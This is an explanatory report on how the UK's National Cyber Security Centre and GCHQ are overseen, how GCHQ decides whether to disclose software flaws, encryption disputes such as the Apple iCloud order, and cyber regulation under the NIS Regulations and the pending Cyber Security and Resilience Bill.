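In November 2026, Horne warned that attacks might soon rise sharply. This warning was easier to check because he based it partly on the number of flaws that software suppliers were fixing, which anyone can count. Alexander Martin could therefore report that fixes had surged but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

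### Who can look inside

| Body | What it can see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Secret documents and witnesses, unless a minister withholds them | Reports with sensitive passages removed |
| Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy | Mostly evidence that witnesses are willing to give in public | Transcripts and reports |
| Public Accounts Committee and other select committees | Public evidence, often with the auditors' findings | Transcripts and reports |
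| National Audit Office | GCHQ's accounts and spending records | One set of accounts for GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, and occasional studies |

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament has the best access. It had eight MPs and one peer in 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2019–2021* (2021). For its inquiry into the headquarters, the committee obtained a letter from GCHQ and the advice that Treasury officials had given Osborne, papers of a kind that few select committees see. It used them to show how GCHQ had steered the decision.

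Even so, because of redactions in the committee's report, the public can't tell whether paying for the office harmed GCHQ's operational work. The committee said GCHQ had postponed investment in "operational capabilities in ***" to pay for it, with asterisks where the government had removed the words. The government replied that the money came from the buildings budget and that no operational work had suffered. The report also appeared in November 2020, four years after the decision and too late to affect the lease.

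The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy has members from both Houses and a wider scope, covering ministers and companies as well as the agencies. This committee got Martin to publicly give figures for the NCSC's funding. But it has no special right to see intelligence, so it has to rely on what officials choose to say about secret work.

Other committees become involved when cyber security affects their subject. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a House of Lords committee had strongly criticised the government's preparations. Such criticism is aimed at ministers, who control legislation and funding, and may be weak evidence of how well the NCSC is doing its own job.

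The National Audit Office has shown that it can examine a secret agency in public. Its 2003 report, *Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) New Accommodation Programme*, found that GCHQ had failed to think through what its move to a new building in Cheltenham would involve. Moving the computers and other technical systems was going to cost £308 million, and keeping part of an old site open until 2012 would add £43 million in running costs. In *GCHQ Accommodation Procurement* (Johnson, 2020), the Prime Minister welcomed scrutiny from both the auditors and the Intelligence and Security Committee.

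Both of these detailed public inquiries were about buildings, which are much easier to discuss openly than intelligence. It is harder to find out whether GCHQ's warnings reach companies in time to be useful. The Intelligence and Security Committee could look at the secret side of that question, and the other committees could ask the companies, but no single body regularly does both and publishes its findings.

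### The most transparent in the world?

On his visit to Dublin in 2018, Martin, then the NCSC's chief executive, called it "the most transparent public cybersecurity agency in the world". The Irish Times doesn't report any ranking or measure behind the claim. He seems to have meant that the centre published an unusual amount of information about threats, which is plausible. The Huawei reports, which came from a board he chaired, lend some support to his claim.

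A better test would be how much outsiders can find out when the agency would rather not tell them. The same Irish Times article describes an audit of Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, a much smaller body inside a government department. Ireland's state auditor reported that the centre appeared to have no strategic plan and that its oversight group had not met since 2015. The auditor also showed that its funding had fallen sharply after 2012 and then recovered to almost €2 million. The findings were unflattering, but the public learned things about the centre's money and management that the British public can't easily learn about the NCSC.

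Martin's claim would be stronger if he had compared the NCSC only with other parts of intelligence agencies. Even then, Canada's cyber centre would be a serious rival. It belongs to the Communications Security Establishment, GCHQ's Canadian counterpart, whose records people can request under Canada's access to information law. Officials can refuse to release damaging material, but they have to consider the request. Britain could try the same with the NCSC's unclassified work, starting with its schools programme and the cost of its public services. It could keep the blanket exemption for the staff in Cheltenham.

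## Can people trust security advice from an agency that also spies?

When a GCHQ analyst finds a flaw in a popular program, the agency can tell the software company, which will fix it for every user, from British hospitals to foreign spies. Or GCHQ can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into the spies' computers, which leaves the hospitals open to attack by anyone else who finds it. GCHQ can't have the flaw fixed only for the hospitals, because they and the spies use the same program.

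Encryption creates a similar conflict. GCHQ benefits from weak encryption when it intercepts other people's conversations and from strong encryption when it protects British ones. People who follow the NCSC's advice may therefore wonder whether the centre has kept quiet about a danger, or recommended a design because it makes GCHQ's interception easier.

### How GCHQ decides which flaws to keep

On 29 November 2018, GCHQ (2018) published its equities process, the procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, and admitted that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find". The American government had published its own version a year earlier.

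The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), a watchdog led by a senior judge, describes three groups in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*.

| Group | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Equities Technical Panel | Specialists from GCHQ, the NCSC, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence | Assesses the flaw |
| Equity Board | Officials from other departments and agencies as needed, under a senior civil servant who usually comes from the NCSC | Decides whether to disclose it |
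| Equities Oversight Committee | Senior officials, under the NCSC's chief executive | Checks that the process works, and can take cases the board passes up |

IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reported that industry experts sit on all three bodies, but IPCO mentions no industry experts. In Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, technology companies welcomed the policy but objected that nearly everyone making the decisions came from the intelligence community. They wanted seats for industry and campaign groups.

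Officials start from the position that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. To keep one secret, they must show what IPCO's *The Equities Process* calls a "clear and overriding national security benefit". The flaw must be useful for intelligence now or in the near future, according to a GCHQ statement reported by Punchline Gloucester, and officials must review the decision within 12 months. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said a flaw might also be kept secret because disclosing it could make users less safe, which could happen if there was no practical way to fix it.

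Officials deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret weigh what anyone could do to reduce the danger, how much intelligence the flaw would provide, and how much harm secrecy could do to Britain and its allies. To judge that harm, they ask how likely somebody else is to find the flaw, which industries use the software and how bad an attack would be, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*.

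The NCSC's chief executive has the final say on disclosure. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* contrasts this with the American process, in which the National Security Agency provides the secretariat. In exceptional cases the chief executive can refer a decision to the Director of GCHQ and then to the Foreign Secretary. On paper, then, the head of the defensive side decides and can choose whether to involve the head of the spying side, but the Director is also the chief executive's boss.

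Some flaws never enter the process. If an ally such as the National Security Agency has already considered a flaw and then shares it, GCHQ won't reconsider whether to disclose it. GCHQ also exempts flaws in products that their makers no longer support and products that are insecure by design, since reporting them would be unlikely to produce a fix. The exemption for flaws shared by allies matters most, because Britain can end up using a flaw in software its own hospitals depend on after only Americans have weighed the risk.

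Whether GCHQ can keep a flaw secret depends partly on how the flaw reaches the NCSC. The centre runs a service for outsiders who spot weaknesses in government websites, and it told SecurityWeek that reports made there stay outside the equities process, so GCHQ can't decide to keep the flaws secret. Security on Screen's *How the NCSC collaborates with industry partners on vulnerability research* reprints the centre's own account of its Vulnerability Research Initiative, in which decisions about disclosing research done with the NCSC do go through the process. GCHQ may therefore decide to use a flaw found by an engineer who joined the scheme to make products safer.

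### A flaw in a remote access program

Suppose an analyst discovers that an outsider can take control of a program by sending it a specially written message. People use the program to reach their office network from home. Thousands of British organisations have it, including hospitals and law firms, and so does a foreign company that GCHQ suspects of buying parts for nuclear weapons.

The technical panel tests the flaw and finds that it works every time and leaves little trace. The specialists who follow the foreign company say they have no other way in. The NCSC's specialists point out that the program is exposed to the internet, so a criminal who found the flaw could use it against every customer within hours. The board asks whether the NCSC could protect British users without revealing anything, perhaps by advising them to put the program behind another layer of security. Some users would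 follow the advice, but most wouldn't act quickly without knowing why.

Much then depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw, which researchers disagree about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studied about 200 secret flaws and the tools for exploiting them, and estimated that outsiders publicly disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, looked at flaws in browsers and phone software that researchers had reported, and put the rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year. Neither figure is ideal for GCHQ's purposes. The lower one misses discoveries by criminals, who don't announce them, and the higher one comes from products that many people were searching at once.

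In this case, the board should probably disclose the flaw. The software is too common and the possible damage too great to keep it secret, even if the chance that someone else will find it is only one in twenty. The argument for secrecy would be much stronger if hardly anyone in Britain used the software.

If the board kept it anyway, a hospital that had installed every update would still be exposed, and would have no way of knowing that its government could have prevented this.

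### What the inspectors found

GCHQ invited IPCO to oversee the process in 2018. SecurityWeek doubted that this oversight would achieve much, because the law forbids IPCO to jeopardise intelligence operations. IPCO's inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and watched a meeting of the Equity Board. They saw careful decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time.

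A board that considers each flaw separately could make ten sensible decisions and still leave the country with a total risk it would not have accepted. If the chance of someone else finding a particular flaw within a year is 5.7%, keeping it secret may look reasonable. But if GCHQ kept ten such flaws, and the chances were independent, there would be a 44% chance of someone else finding at least one of them within the year. At 15% each, the chance would be 80%.

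The inspectors also wanted better oversight by ministers, and expected GCHQ to begin sending the Foreign Secretary an annual report on the process. By January 2022 they were satisfied that the process was "working effectively" and that officials recorded their reasons in enough detail, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022*. But GCHQ runs the process for the whole of government, and IPCO now wanted to know how it dealt with flaws that other public bodies had found or bought.

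The question about bought flaws matters because a police force can buy a hacking tool without learning which flaws it exploits. *The Future of Vulnerabilities Equities Processes Around the World* (Herpig and Schwartz, 2019) argues that a government's process should cover tools it buys or rents, and that the process itself should be set out in law. In Britain, regulations have required IPCO to oversee the process since 8 December 2022, but the panels and criteria are still GCHQ's own policy.

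The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the equities process among eight responsibilities IPCO has taken on since 2017 without extra money. Its budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could reduce how often or how thoroughly it inspects.

### The flaws GCHQ gave away, and the ones it kept

GCHQ's security arm was reporting flaws to companies well before it published the process. Motherboard, a technology news site, counted more than 20 in the first few months of 2016, including some in the iPhone's software. In 2017 Microsoft credited the NCSC with finding serious flaws in the program that scans Windows computers for viruses.

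The most impressive disclosure was BlueKeep, a flaw that Microsoft announced in May 2019. It let an outsider take complete control of a computer running an older version of Windows, without a password. Microsoft thought it so dangerous that it issued fixes even for the unsupported Windows XP. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, calls it the kind of flaw that intelligence agencies prize.

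Nicholas Weaver, an American security researcher, saw three possible explanations for GCHQ's reporting of the BlueKeep flaw. GCHQ might have found it and reported it straight away. It might have used the flaw for years and reported it only when an adversary discovered it. Or it might have caught an adversary using it. Weaver thought all three would reflect well on the agency, but they suggest different policies. In the first case, GCHQ gave up a valuable spying tool to protect the public, while in the second it left the public exposed until the tool became too dangerous to keep. Weaver asked GCHQ to say which was true. It has not publicly done so, which makes BlueKeep weaker evidence for the process than it first appears.

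Hannigan told The Cipher Brief in 2017 that Britain and America released over 90% of the flaws they found. He argued that an agency with no flaws to use could not get into a terrorist network, since "you can't ring them up and ask for their login details". The percentage is only partly reassuring, because it counts a minor fault in a little-used program the same as one as serious as BlueKeep. An agency that found 500 flaws in a year could also release 90% of them and still keep 50.

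GCHQ does not publish how many flaws it discloses or keeps, or how long it keeps them. Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure told SecurityWeek that the public should have the totals but did not need the details. US intelligence agencies have since reported that their government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that officials had also considered in earlier years, but they did not say how many it kept. A similar British figure seems unlikely to help an enemy.

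An incident in late 2022 shows how little the public is told about British decisions of this kind. The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges* quotes the Intelligence and Security Committee's account of it. GCHQ had concluded under its equities process that "it had no option but to ***" in order to avoid an unacceptable risk to cyber security. The asterisks replace the action GCHQ took.

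### A telephone standard with a master key

A flaw is usually somebody's mistake. In encryption, the argument is often about access that somebody has designed on purpose.

In January 2016 Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, criticised MIKEY-SAKKE, a method CESG had developed for encrypting phone calls. In most modern encrypted calls, the two phones agree a secret key that nobody else holds. MIKEY-SAKKE instead relies on a central server, which uses a master key to make a private key for each user, normally a new one every month. When Alice rings Bob, her phone picks a key for the call and locks it using Bob's phone number and some public information from the server. Bob's phone unlocks it with his private key. But whoever controls the server can also make Bob's private key and use it to unlock recordings of his old calls.

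Murdoch argued in *Insecure by Design* (2016) that the master key made undetectable mass surveillance possible, and that anyone who broke into the server would gain the same power. He also pointed out that CESG would certify secure voice products for government use only if they supported the standard. Companies that wanted government customers therefore had a reason to build in the master key.

GCHQ replied that each organisation could run its own server, so there was no single key to the nation's calls. Employers have good reasons to want such access, since a bank may have to keep records of its traders' calls and a police force may need to investigate an officer. The international body that sets mobile phone standards later adopted MIKEY-SAKKE for the emergency services, where a controller must manage large groups of users quickly.

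The design was reasonable for an organisation entitled to listen to its own staff's calls, but a poor choice for private calls between members of the public. CESG did not hide the existence of the master key, which the published specification described. The criticism still damaged trust, because people are more suspicious of a method that lets an outsider listen to calls when its designer works for GCHQ.

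### The ghost in the chat

On the day GCHQ published the equities process, Levy and Crispin Robinson published *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018) on the American website Lawfare. Robinson was GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis (codebreaking), so a senior defender and a senior codebreaker wrote the paper together.

Levy and Robinson wanted a way for police and intelligence agencies to read a suspect's messages without weakening encryption for everyone. In an encrypted group chat, the company's server tells each phone who the members are and which key to use for each one. They suggested that the company could add an investigator to the list and stop the phones from announcing the new member. The suspects' phones would then encrypt every message for the investigator as well. Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached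 to telephone wires, and said that governments should not have unlimited access or expect to succeed every time.

The encryption itself would still work. But in May 2019, 47 organisations and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, signed an open letter arguing that people also need to know who is in an encrypted chat, and that the company would have to change its software to mislead them about this. Many apps let two people compare a code to check that nobody has come between them, and the company would have to defeat that check too. Once the software could hide a member, a hacker or another government might use the same feature.

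Levy thanked the signatories and said the idea had always been hypothetical and meant to start a discussion. The critics were right about the main technical question, because secretly changing who can read a message defeats the purpose of encrypting it. Their fear of misuse was supported in 2024, when American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies. News reports said the hackers had reached systems the companies used to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

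Levy and Robinson returned to the subject in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), which they said was not government policy. They described several ways adults harm children online and argued that each needed a different response. They saw no reason why software on a phone couldn't safely look for child abuse images before encrypting a message. They suggested that child protection groups in several countries vouch for the list of forbidden images, to stop governments adding other material to it.

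Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and colleagues had already argued against this kind of scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). They said it would in effect search everyone's phone without grounds for suspicion, and that criminals could learn to fool it. The proposal to share control of the list answers part of this criticism, but a government could still pass a law requiring companies to use a longer list.

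### The order to Apple

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted data in iCloud, where people back up their phones. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Such a notice requires a company to be able to provide data when officials produce a warrant. A judge from IPCO must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal that it exists.

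Apple normally holds the keys to much of what people store in iCloud, so it can hand over a backup if a court orders it to. Since 2022 it had offered Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves the keys only on the customer's devices, so Apple could not read that data for the Home Office or anyone else. On 21 February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off later. iMessage and FaceTime conversations stayed encrypted, though a backup can contain copies of messages.

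A few weeks later the security researcher Alec Muffett noticed that some NCSC advice had disappeared. In October 2024 the centre had published security tips for barristers and solicitors that recommended Advanced Data Protection. TechCrunch, a technology news site, found in March 2025 that the old address led to a different page, which didn't mention the setting. Copies of the original survive in the Internet Archive, so there is no real doubt that the NCSC had given the advice.

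The reason for removing the page is less certain. British lawyers who had not already turned the setting on could no longer do so, so the advice was out of date and needed changing. But the NCSC could have explained that the setting was no longer available in Britain and told lawyers how else to protect their backups. Removing the page without an explanation made it look as though the Home Office had overruled the government's security experts, whether or not it had.

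Apple challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal refused the Home Office's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand, which could have affected Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time covering only British users.

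The NCSC did not issue either order. But the Home Secretary can require a company to remove a protection the NCSC has recommended. No published procedure gives the NCSC's chief executive the same authority over such an order as they have over a software flaw.

### One agency or two

Infosecurity Magazine quotes Levy's argument that moving the NCSC out of GCHQ would make the problem of hidden flaws worse. The rest of the intelligence community would keep looking for them, but the NCSC would probably hear about fewer and have less say over what happened to them. This is the best argument for the present arrangement. A separate defensive agency might never learn of the flaw in the remote access program, and then it could not argue for disclosing it.

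Defenders also learn from attackers, because people who have broken into networks professionally know which precautions hinder an intruder and which only look good in an audit.

Both arguments depend on the defenders having enough rank to win disputes with the spying side. Hannigan admits that GCHQ long treated protective work as secondary, and an NCSC with a junior head would probably lose most of those disputes to colleagues who could point to a terrorist plot. The chief executive's seat on GCHQ's board and final say over flaws are therefore essential. But outsiders can't see how often the chief executive has used that authority against the spying side.

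The case for separation rests more on public advice than on flaws. The best-known warning comes from America, where in 2006 the standards institute NIST approved Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain numbers in the standard could have kept a secret that let them predict its output and break encryption that relied on it. NIST told people to stop using Dual EC in 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper discovered that an intruder had replaced the Dual EC numbers in its firewalls, apparently to read its customers' traffic.

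Nothing comparable has come to light about the NCSC. A cyber security agency outside GCHQ would still find it easier to give blunt advice on encryption, because nobody would suspect it of wanting to read the messages. France keeps cyber defence and spying in separate bodies. But a separate agency would still face pressure. The Home Office could have sent Apple the same order, and ministers could have pressed a civil service agency to take down the same page.

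A smaller reform might achieve much of the benefit. The NCSC could publish its assessment of how any proposed power would affect security, as it does for other technical questions, and ministers could then explain why they were going ahead anyway. GCHQ could also release yearly totals of the flaws it discloses and those it keeps secret.

### Do people hold back?

Most of the evidence on trust is indirect. YouGov asked the British public about surveillance in October 2013, a few months after the first Snowden stories. Only 19% thought the security services had too many powers, while 42% thought the balance was about right and 22% wanted the services to have more. In *Public Perceptions of UK Intelligence* (2022), Daniel Lomas and Stephen Ward found broad support for the agencies but limited knowledge of what they do. These results are weak evidence of trust in the NCSC in particular, because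 someone can approve of GCHQ's pursuit of terrorists and still hesitate to let it look at their employer's network.

The government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey has asked businesses that didn't report their worst breach why they kept it private. The most common answer is that the breach wasn't serious enough, and others say they didn't know whom to tell or saw no benefit. Fear of GCHQ is not among the main reasons. But most of these businesses are small and had minor breaches, so their answers are a poor guide to what a telecoms company or a foreign bank might think. On larger firms, Martin told MPs and peers that critically important companies had never generally refused to cooperate, but he was not a neutral witness, and a company can cooperate while still withholding information.

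No survey seems to have asked large companies whether the NCSC's link with GCHQ makes them share less with it. The clearest distrust comes from cryptographers, privacy campaigners and the technology companies that signed the 2019 letter. They are a small group, but the NCSC needs them more than it needs most others. For example, Microsoft had to write the fix for BlueKeep, and Apple decides how well iPhones protect their British users.

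## What does the NCSC do for the regulators that can compel?

Microsoft and Apple can keep their distance from the NCSC if they distrust GCHQ, because the centre can't demand anything from them. Its founders chose not to make it a regulator, partly because the existing regulators already knew their industries. For example, updating an office laptop takes a few minutes, but updating the computer that controls chlorine at a water treatment works may mean shutting the works. A water inspector will ask about that risk, which a GCHQ codebreaker might overlook.

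The founders also thought companies would stop talking to a body that could fine them. A company under attack may need to admit that it skipped an update or ignored a warning, and its lawyers will be much more reluctant to allow that if the listener is collecting evidence for a penalty.

The fear was reasonable, but regulators do sometimes get candid reports. The Civil Aviation Authority can ground airlines, yet they still tell it about near misses, partly because rules protect staff who report honest mistakes. The Record reported in November 2025 that water companies had told the Drinking Water Inspectorate about five cyber attacks in less than two years, though they had no duty to do so because the affected systems were outside the scope of the law. Five is a small number, and nobody knows how many attacks the companies did not report.

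Two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures, ministers would also have found it hard to propose letting an intelligence agency enter companies' premises and fine them. They left those powers with other bodies and had the NCSC advise those bodies.

### The NIS Regulations

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS Regulations) came into force in May 2018 to implement a European Union directive. They require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report serious incidents, and they place similar duties on some digital companies. In a 2026 debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a minister told Parliament, "We regulate only where we must." Size thresholds exclude many smaller organisations.

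| Sector | Who enforces the rules in England | Example of who is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas | The energy secretary and Ofgem | Electricity suppliers with more than 250,000 customers |
| Drinking water | The environment secretary, through the Drinking Water Inspectorate | Companies supplying at least 200,000 people |
| Health | The health secretary | NHS trusts |
| Air transport | The transport secretary and the Civil Aviation Authority | Airports with more than 10 million passengers a year |
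| Digital infrastructure | Ofcom | The registry for .uk web addresses |
| Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services | The Information Commission | Providers too large to count as small businesses |

Banks are missing because the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority already regulate their security under other rules. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own authorities for some sectors, which is partly why Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus* counts 12 regulators.

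These regulators, called competent authorities, can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to fix what is wrong. They can also fine it up to £17 million if a serious breach put the service at significant risk, or up to £1 million for a minor one. So far, at least in public, they have relied much more on inspections and improvement plans than on fines.

The regulations give GCHQ two jobs, and the NCSC does both. It is the national point of contact for foreign authorities, for example when an attack on a British cloud company also affects hospitals in Ireland. It is also the national incident response team, so regulators must pass on the incident reports they receive. Its third job, advising regulators on technical questions, comes from its general role as technical authority. An energy regulator might ask the NCSC whether a company's reason for delaying an update makes sense, but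 the regulator must decide how to act on the answer.

A company currently has up to 72 hours to tell its regulator about an incident that significantly disrupts its service. The hypothetical water company's direct call to the NCSC about its Sunday-night break-in was voluntary.

### How a regulator judges a water company

"Appropriate and proportionate" is too vague for an inspector to use on its own, so the NCSC published the Cyber Assessment Framework in 2018. Regulators use it to judge how well an organisation manages its cyber risk. Version 4.0, from August 2025, has four objectives divided into 14 principles.

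| Objective | Principles | Example of what a principle covers |
|---|---|---|
| A. Managing security risk | 4 | Knowing which suppliers the service depends on |
| B. Protecting against cyber attack | 6 | Controlling who can log in |
| C. Detecting cyber security events | 2 | Monitoring systems for signs of an intruder |
| D. Minimising the impact of incidents | 2 | Having a plan to restore the service |

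The principles break down into 41 "contributing outcomes", which are results the organisation should reach. For each outcome, the NCSC lists indicators of good practice, short statements that are true or false of the organisation. These indicators lead to a rating of "achieved", "not achieved" or, for many outcomes, "partially achieved". Version 4.0 added outcomes on understanding how attackers work and on developing software securely.

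The water company's board refused to separate its office network from the network at its treatment works. Outcome B5.b, "design for resilience", covers this. The company rates itself "partially achieved" and sends the Drinking Water Inspectorate a network diagram, its firewall settings and a list of people who can log in to the treatment works network. The diagram shows both networks sharing the same equipment, with a firewall between them.

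An inspector visits and finds that engineers use one of the control computers to read equipment manuals on the web. Web access from such a system is one of the indicators for "not achieved", and one true statement in that column is normally enough, so the inspector lowers the rating. The company blocks web access within a week, which brings it back to "partially achieved", because the firewall keeps the two networks apart. To reach "achieved", it would have to do the expensive work the board turned down, giving the treatment works separate equipment and separately managed user accounts so that a thief with an office administrator's password couldn't get in.

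Whether "partially achieved" is good enough depends on the sector's profile, a list of the ratings a regulator expects. Regulators set these profiles with the NCSC's help. A basic profile covers common attacks, and an enhanced one covers more capable attackers. The inspectorate has asked water companies to move towards the enhanced profile during the 2025 to 2030 investment period. If the enhanced profile required "achieved" here, the inspectorate would first ask for an improvement plan. If the board still refused, the inspectorate could issue an enforcement notice listing the work and a deadline, then fine the company if it ignored the notice.

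The board could still argue, because the law requires proportionate measures rather than a particular rating, and the NCSC warns against treating the indicators as a checklist. The company might show that staff can run its treatment works safely by hand for a week. The inspector would then need to know whether a capable attacker could also damage the pumps, which is a good question for the NCSC. The inspectorate would also have to consider who pays, because the industry's price regulator limits how much of the cost the company can add to customers' bills.

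This arrangement gives the NCSC's advice much more force than the "10 Steps", without making the centre responsible for the penalty. Its weakness is that assessments can be inconsistent. Two inspectors can disagree about whether the same firewall separates the networks well enough, and a company may overrate its own security before an inspection.

### Telecoms gets a stricter version

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gives telecoms companies less freedom than the framework gives a water company. The Act contains general duties to prevent and prepare for security failures, and regulations made in 2022 add more specific ones. A government code of practice sets out the detail, based on the NCSC's analysis of how attackers could get into British networks. For example, staff who can change settings across a whole network should do so from locked-down computers that can't receive email,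 because otherwise one infected attachment could give an attacker control of the network. The code's deadlines run into 2028, with the earliest set for the largest companies.

A company can depart from the code, but Ofcom can make it explain why, and Ofcom and the courts take the code into account. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day while a breach continues. Such detailed rules are easier to write for telecoms than for essential services in general, because a few large operators buy similar equipment and face similar attacks. Detailed rules also go out of date faster.

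The other half of the Act lets ministers restrict a named supplier on national security grounds. Ministers used this power to make the removal of Huawei from 5G compulsory. They can consider the quality of a supplier's engineering, who owns the supplier, and whether a foreign state could influence it. The NCSC can assess the engineering, but ministers have to judge the ownership and the risk of foreign influence. Ofcom collects information on whether operators are obeying, and ministers decide on any penalty.

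### What the NCSC tells a regulator

Regulators need to know what attackers are doing, and the NCSC can brief them on that without identifying a victim. The hard case is a company that has confided in the NCSC but has not told its regulator.

In September 2023 Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, and John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, signed a memorandum on how their organisations would share information about cyber attacks. The NCSC promised not to give the commissioner's office information from a company it was helping unless the company agreed. It would encourage the company to report the breach, but would not report it on its behalf. The commissioner's office agreed to give the NCSC general information about the attacks reported to it, and details of particular incidents if they were nationally significant. Both would try not to hinder a company still fighting off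 an attack.

The memorandum also gave companies a reason to call the NCSC, because the commissioner would recognise such cooperation when setting a fine. The commissioner did so after a 2022 ransomware attack on Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS, disrupted the 111 medical helpline. The commissioner planned to fine Advanced £6.09 million but reduced this to £3.07 million in March 2025, partly because the company had worked closely with the NCSC, the National Crime Agency and the NHS. The commissioner has not said how much of the reduction was for calling the NCSC, so companies can't work out in advance how much a call would lower a fine.

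Because the NCSC promises confidentiality, its staff may know that criminals have stolen thousands of people's medical records while the regulator responsible for those records does not. The company would usually be breaking data protection law if it stayed silent, but the NCSC would leave it to the company to tell the regulator.

The NCSC's promise is also weaker than it may sound to a company, because it is a policy and the company cannot enforce a memorandum as a contract. The Intelligence Services Act allows GCHQ to disclose information when necessary for its own functions or for criminal proceedings. The NCSC still has a strong interest in keeping its word, because one well-known betrayal would make later victims hesitate to come forward.

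### A bill that sends reports to the NCSC

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would rewrite much of the NIS regime. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025, and it reached the House of Lords in June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Peers defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. At the start of December it was therefore close to becoming law, but companies didn't yet have to obey it, and much of it will need further regulations before they have to.

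| | NIS Regulations now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Essential services and three kinds of digital company | Also data centres, larger IT service companies, big managers of electricity demand and designated critical suppliers |
| Incidents to report | Those that significantly disrupt a service | Also serious intrusions that have not yet disrupted anything |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full report |
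| Who gets the report | The regulator, which informs the NCSC | The regulator and the NCSC |
| Largest fine for a security breach | £17 million | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, in the bill as introduced |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate medium and large IT service companies for the first time, according to Computer Weekly. One of these companies may hold the administrator passwords of hundreds of customers, and APT10 has broken into such firms to reach their clients. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says the bill also covers companies able to switch at least 300 megawatts of demand from car chargers, heating and similar appliances. An attacker who switched all of that demand on at once could destabilise the electricity grid.

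The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) has a separate clause that would let regulators designate critical suppliers one by one. London hospitals depended on Synnovis for blood tests, which shows why a hospital's own security isn't enough.

The wider definition of an incident may matter most to the NCSC. If a foreign state hides in a power company's network for two years, waiting for a war, it disrupts nothing, so at present the company may have no duty to report it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives this kind of preparation as an example of what companies would have to report. With such reports, the NCSC could look for the same intruder in other companies' networks. Its incident figures would also rise, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

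The 24 hours begin only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring could report very late without missing the deadline. After its full report, an IT service company, data centre or digital provider would also have to warn any customers the incident had probably harmed. Business Quarter points out that a genuine warning asking people to change their passwords looks much like a scam.

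### More power for ministers

Ministers would gain the power to order regulators and the organisations they oversee to act against a threat to national security. Cyber Exchange's *Government introduces the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* names Thames Water and NHS trusts as organisations that could receive such an order, which might require them to isolate a high-risk system. In urgent cases, the NCSC's technical advice could become an order within hours. A bad order would also do damage faster than bad advice, because a hospital can question advice before switching a system off.

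In August 2026 the government proposed going further. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a possible ban on essential services buying from risky suppliers, and *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports late amendments to the bill for this purpose. For water, energy, transport and health, this would mean an approach like the one ministers used against Huawei. The NCSC's advice on Huawei's equipment drew on years of inspections, and it is unlikely to know nearly as much about every maker of pumps or hospital scanners.

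Another late amendment, tabled on 19 October, is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, which says later regulations will set out the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models. She argues that if a power company used a model, its developer could count as a critical supplier. Her article is an opinion piece and presents the powers at their broadest, but her complaint about timing is fair, because the government added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

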